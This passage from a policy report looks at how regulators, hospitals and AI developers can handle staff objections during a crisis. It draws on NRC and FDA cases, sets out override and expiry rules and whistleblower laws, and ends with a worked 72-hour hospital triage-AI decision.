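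The target is 135 business days for the decision and 77 for an appeal, about ten months in total, though managers can get extensions. Senior officials are supposed to act sooner if an objection appears to have immediate safety significance. The 2023 revision also added a rapid resolution process.

A 2017 case shows why the timing of a review matters. One of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one generator, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes the differing opinions that staff filed against the extensions. A panel reviewing such opinions may now take up to 135 business days. If it took that long, it would answer about four months after a 62-day permission had ended.

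Staff have complained about slowness too. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) draws on more than 400 concerns about the two processes, which the NRC collected from staff surveys, interviews and written comments. Some staff doubted that the reviewers were independent and objective, or that people could trust the process. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others. The number of concerns also does not show what share of staff would be afraid to object.

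Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the processes would be worth having even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff should be able to express their views and get a reply. That aim is reasonable, but the processes don't give staff a veto, because a manager makes the decision and the disputed position usually stays in force while the panel works.

Critics have also complained about how much effort it takes to handle objections. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argues that the agency must hear differing views without devoting disproportionate resources to them. Harrison's interviewees wanted the effort to match the importance of the issue, but opposed making objections harder to file. In an emergency, a quick first look at every objection and a full panel only for the serious ones would serve both aims.

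### The testing delay of February 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States suggests that a veto can also lead to deaths. Hospital laboratories normally did not need FDA review to use tests they had developed themselves. But after the Health Secretary's emergency finding of 4 February 2020, the FDA required them to get authorisation for their own coronavirus tests.

The FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day, and the CDC sent kits to state laboratories. Many laboratories could not get the kits to work because one component gave false signals. The CDC acknowledged the problem on 12 February. On 24 February the association that represents public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. The FDA changed its policy on 29 February, 17 days after the CDC acknowledged the problem. An outbreak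 that doubles every four days grows about nineteenfold in that time, although earlier testing alone would not have stopped it.

Researchers in Seattle had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study, and on 25 February they began testing them for the coronavirus without permission. They soon found it in a teenager who had not travelled recently, evidence that the virus was spreading locally. The officials who told them to stop had a legitimate argument, because the laboratory was not certified to give patients results and participants had not agreed to this use of their samples. But the result was important, and following the rules would have delayed it.

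Laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use their own tests, so the agency could keep a test out of use without finding a fault in it. The requirement also had no fallback if the official kit failed. But dropping the review caused problems too, because two-thirds of the first 125 applications from laboratories had faults in design or validation. South Korea's central evaluation suggests a better solution: keep the independent check, but prepare it in advance and make it fast. A country could arrange for certified laboratories to start using their own tests if the official one fails, as long as they send a share of samples elsewhere for checking.

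### Rules to settle before the crisis

A limit published before the crisis is harder to dismiss as one invented to block a single product, as the FDA's two-month rule for vaccines showed. For advanced AI, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A sponsor can evade such a limit by choosing one the product already meets, or by relabelling the use so that a weaker limit applies, so somebody else should classify the use. If a new disease makes the old limit unsuitable, the organisation can change it, but should do so before anyone sees the test results.

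Early in a crisis, after a few dozen clean runs, the sponsor cannot prove that the system is safe and the objector cannot prove that it is dangerous, so the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Putting the burden on the sponsor prevents a repeat of Challenger, where engineers were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. But a standard that nobody could meet in time amounts to a ban. The standard should depend on how much harm a mistake could do before anyone can correct it. A sponsor may try to escape the burden by starting a "pilot", so that the objector appears to be asking for a change to something that already works.

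Another safeguard is to let one person stop a deployment but require two to start it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly passes 20% of bad systems and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. If two independent reviewers must both approve, only 4% of bad systems get through, but 36% of good ones are blocked. A single objection should therefore lead to a rapid second review instead of a final rejection. The second approval adds little if both reviewers read the same summary from the supplier, or if the sponsor can choose two people who depend on the sponsor for promotion.

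A time limit keeps a reviewer from blocking a system by doing nothing, but it needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a sponsor can send 400 pages on a Friday evening and wait for the time to run out. If it counts as refusal, an overloaded office can hold up a useful product indefinitely, much as in February 2020. A better rule sends the unanswered request to a named deputy with a short deadline, and keeps the system in shadow mode if the deputy does not answer either. Sponsors could still evade this by repeatedly submitting "new" versions, so each version should restart the clock only for the parts that changed.

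Sometimes the people in charge should override the objection. If they have to put the override in writing, sign it, and disclose it, they can't claim later that they did not know, and people higher up learn that there is a dispute. According to Harrison, the FDA's drug centre requires a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation to explain why in a memo. Harrison also reports that the FDA's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible. People usually get round the rule by getting the objection withdrawn, as Thiokol's was, so that there is nothing to override. The record should therefore keep the original objection and, if its author changes their mind, the reason for the change.

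An expiry clause stops a temporary permission from becoming permanent by neglect. Managers can defeat it by renewing the permission automatically, so renewal should require new evidence and, ideally, approval from a different person. A useful tool could also lapse in the middle of a surge if nobody has time to renew it, so someone should schedule the review well before the permission expires.

All of this assumes that staff can turn the system off. In the decision model earlier in the report, even a modest chance that a failed system would stay in use made testing first the better choice. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends building shutdown switches into AI systems and suggests scenario exercises for decision-makers. Rehearsing a shutdown can reveal that the old paper forms are gone or that only one engineer has the password. The rehearsal is much less informative if the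 team holds it on a quiet afternoon with its most experienced staff.

### Legal protection for AI staff who object

Staff will use these arrangements only if they can object without losing their jobs. Four measures are relevant to AI workers.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees of advanced AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |
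| EU whistleblower directive | Expressly covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from 1 January 2027 | No whistleblower clause of its own, so staff rely on general state labour law | Under that general law, illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
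| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to serious dangers |

SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers with power to investigate, so an internal objection can be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A triage program that harms patients one at a time would not normally qualify. An engineer who notices a danger but does not work on safety may not be protected either, though other employment laws might help.

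The EU directive covers more people and allows for emergencies. Staff normally report to their employer or to a public authority, which may take three months to respond, but they can go straight to the public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The directive's protection is narrower in that staff must report a breach of the law, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A safety specialist at a hospital supplier could therefore have a sound technical objection but no breach to report, at least under the AI Act.

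SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Zhang and colleagues note that SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Staff can cite a published framework as a specific promise. None of these measures lets an employee stop a release, and a court may take years to decide whether an employer retaliated.

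### Proposals made for AI

*Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, June 2020) argued that a pandemic requires faster ethical review of AI. Their summary, CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), asks for at least a rapid process for foreseeing risks, checks that systems behave as intended, and continuing independent oversight. It suggests that these measures could speed up useful deployments by strengthening public trust. That is plausible, but the February 2020 delay suggests that the speed has to come from preparation. Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, reports that Whittlestone also wanted technical expertise at every level of AI's development and use. These proposals would improve the advice decision-makers receive, but independent overseers have a veto only if they can stop a deployment.

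*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes giving individual engineers more power to refuse. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products and would have to follow mandatory technical and ethical standards. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care would risk losing their livelihoods. Sharma's opening example is the rush of AI tools for COVID-19, some of which developers built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Under this proposal, an engineer told to ship an untested triage tool could reply that they would lose their licence for doing so, and any engineer who replaced them would face the same rule.

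Sharma says these tools "hurt real people", but the evaluations covered earlier did not establish that. Licensing would also miss some of these decisions, because a hospital manager is often the one who switches on a supplier's program for a new use. In a crisis, licensing could keep out competent volunteers unless the licensing body had prepared temporary permits in advance. A profession that polices itself may also protect its members.

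Other proposals would have governments write their emergency measures in advance. Chatham House recommends crisis powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, with judicial limits and strict transparency to prevent abuse. It also suggests giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response. Like Zhang and colleagues, it is mainly concerned with emergencies that AI causes or makes worse, but a hospital or regulator that wants to use AI in an ordinary emergency needs much the same preparation. A defined trigger would have been useful in February 2020, when no rule set out what should happen if the official test failed.

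### A 72-hour decision

The invented hospital from the first section shows how these rules fit together. A pandemic brings 100 patients a day to its emergency department. So many nurses are ill that patients are seen in order of arrival, unless someone notices that they look very sick. The department's director wants to send home anyone the risk program does not flag.

The hospital wrote its rules the year before. The clinical safety lead, who reports to a committee of the board, can veto any new use. Only the chief executive and the medical director, acting together, can override the veto. If the safety lead misses a deadline, a deputy has four hours to answer, and the program stays in shadow mode until someone answers.

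| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 8 am) | The director makes a written request. The safety lead confirms the published limit: at most 1% of patients sent home may need intensive care within two days. |
| 4 | The program starts running on all new arrivals in shadow mode. Analysts also run it on the records of 400 earlier pandemic patients. |
| 14 | Of those 400, 40 had needed intensive care. The program flagged 32 of them, and 36 of the other 360. |
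| 16 | The safety lead vetoes sending patients home. The director asks to use the flags to reorder the queue instead. |
| 24 | The safety lead confirms the limit for reordering: in a live test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be above 50%. |
| 44 | Staff rehearse switching the program off. The night shift cannot find the instructions, so the team rewrites them and repeats the drill 12 hours later. |
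| 68 | Two-day outcomes are in for the first 67 shadow-mode patients. Seven needed intensive care, and the program had flagged six. The safety lead objects that this is too few. |
| 71 | The chief executive and medical director sign an override. |
| 72 (Thursday, 8 am) | Staff start using the flags in one of the department's two waiting areas. |
| 120 (Saturday, 8 am) | The permission expires. |

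The first veto is easy to defend. Of the 400 earlier patients, the program left 332 unflagged, and eight of those (2.4%) needed intensive care. With 100 arrivals a day, using it would mean sending home about two people a day who would soon need intensive care.

The second objection is also correct, because six out of seven is compatible with a true sensitivity of only 42%. The executives override it because waiting for enough cases would leave seriously ill people in the queue for about two more days, and even a sensitivity of 42% is much better than random selection. The program flags about 17% of patients, so a random selection of the same size would find about 17% of those who will need intensive care.

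The override records the objection in the safety lead's own words, followed by the executives' reasons. It requires that a doctor still sees every patient, that nobody waits more than four hours because they were not flagged, and that nurses can move anyone forward. The board's chair receives a copy the same day, and the hospital publishes the override within a week. Over the next 48 hours, about 100 patients will pass through the chosen waiting area, and ten of them will need intensive care. If the earlier results hold, the program will move eight of those ten forward and leave the other two waiting longer.

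By Saturday morning the hospital will know the outcomes for the roughly 283 patients who arrived between the start of shadow mode and the start of live use. The safety lead bases the renewal only on these patients, because once the program is in live use, early treatment could keep a correctly flagged patient out of intensive care and make the flag look wrong. If the program flagged 21 of 28 patients who needed intensive care, the lower end of the interval would be 55%, and the safety lead could approve two more weeks. If it flagged only 15, the lower end would be 34%, and use would stop at 8 am without anyone having to order it. A second override would also need the board chair's signature.

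This plan is most likely to fail through informal use. A tired doctor with a full waiting room may start treating a missing flag as a reason to send someone home, which is the use the safety lead vetoed on Monday. So the safety lead checks each day how many unflagged patients went home, and how quickly, compared with the other waiting area.
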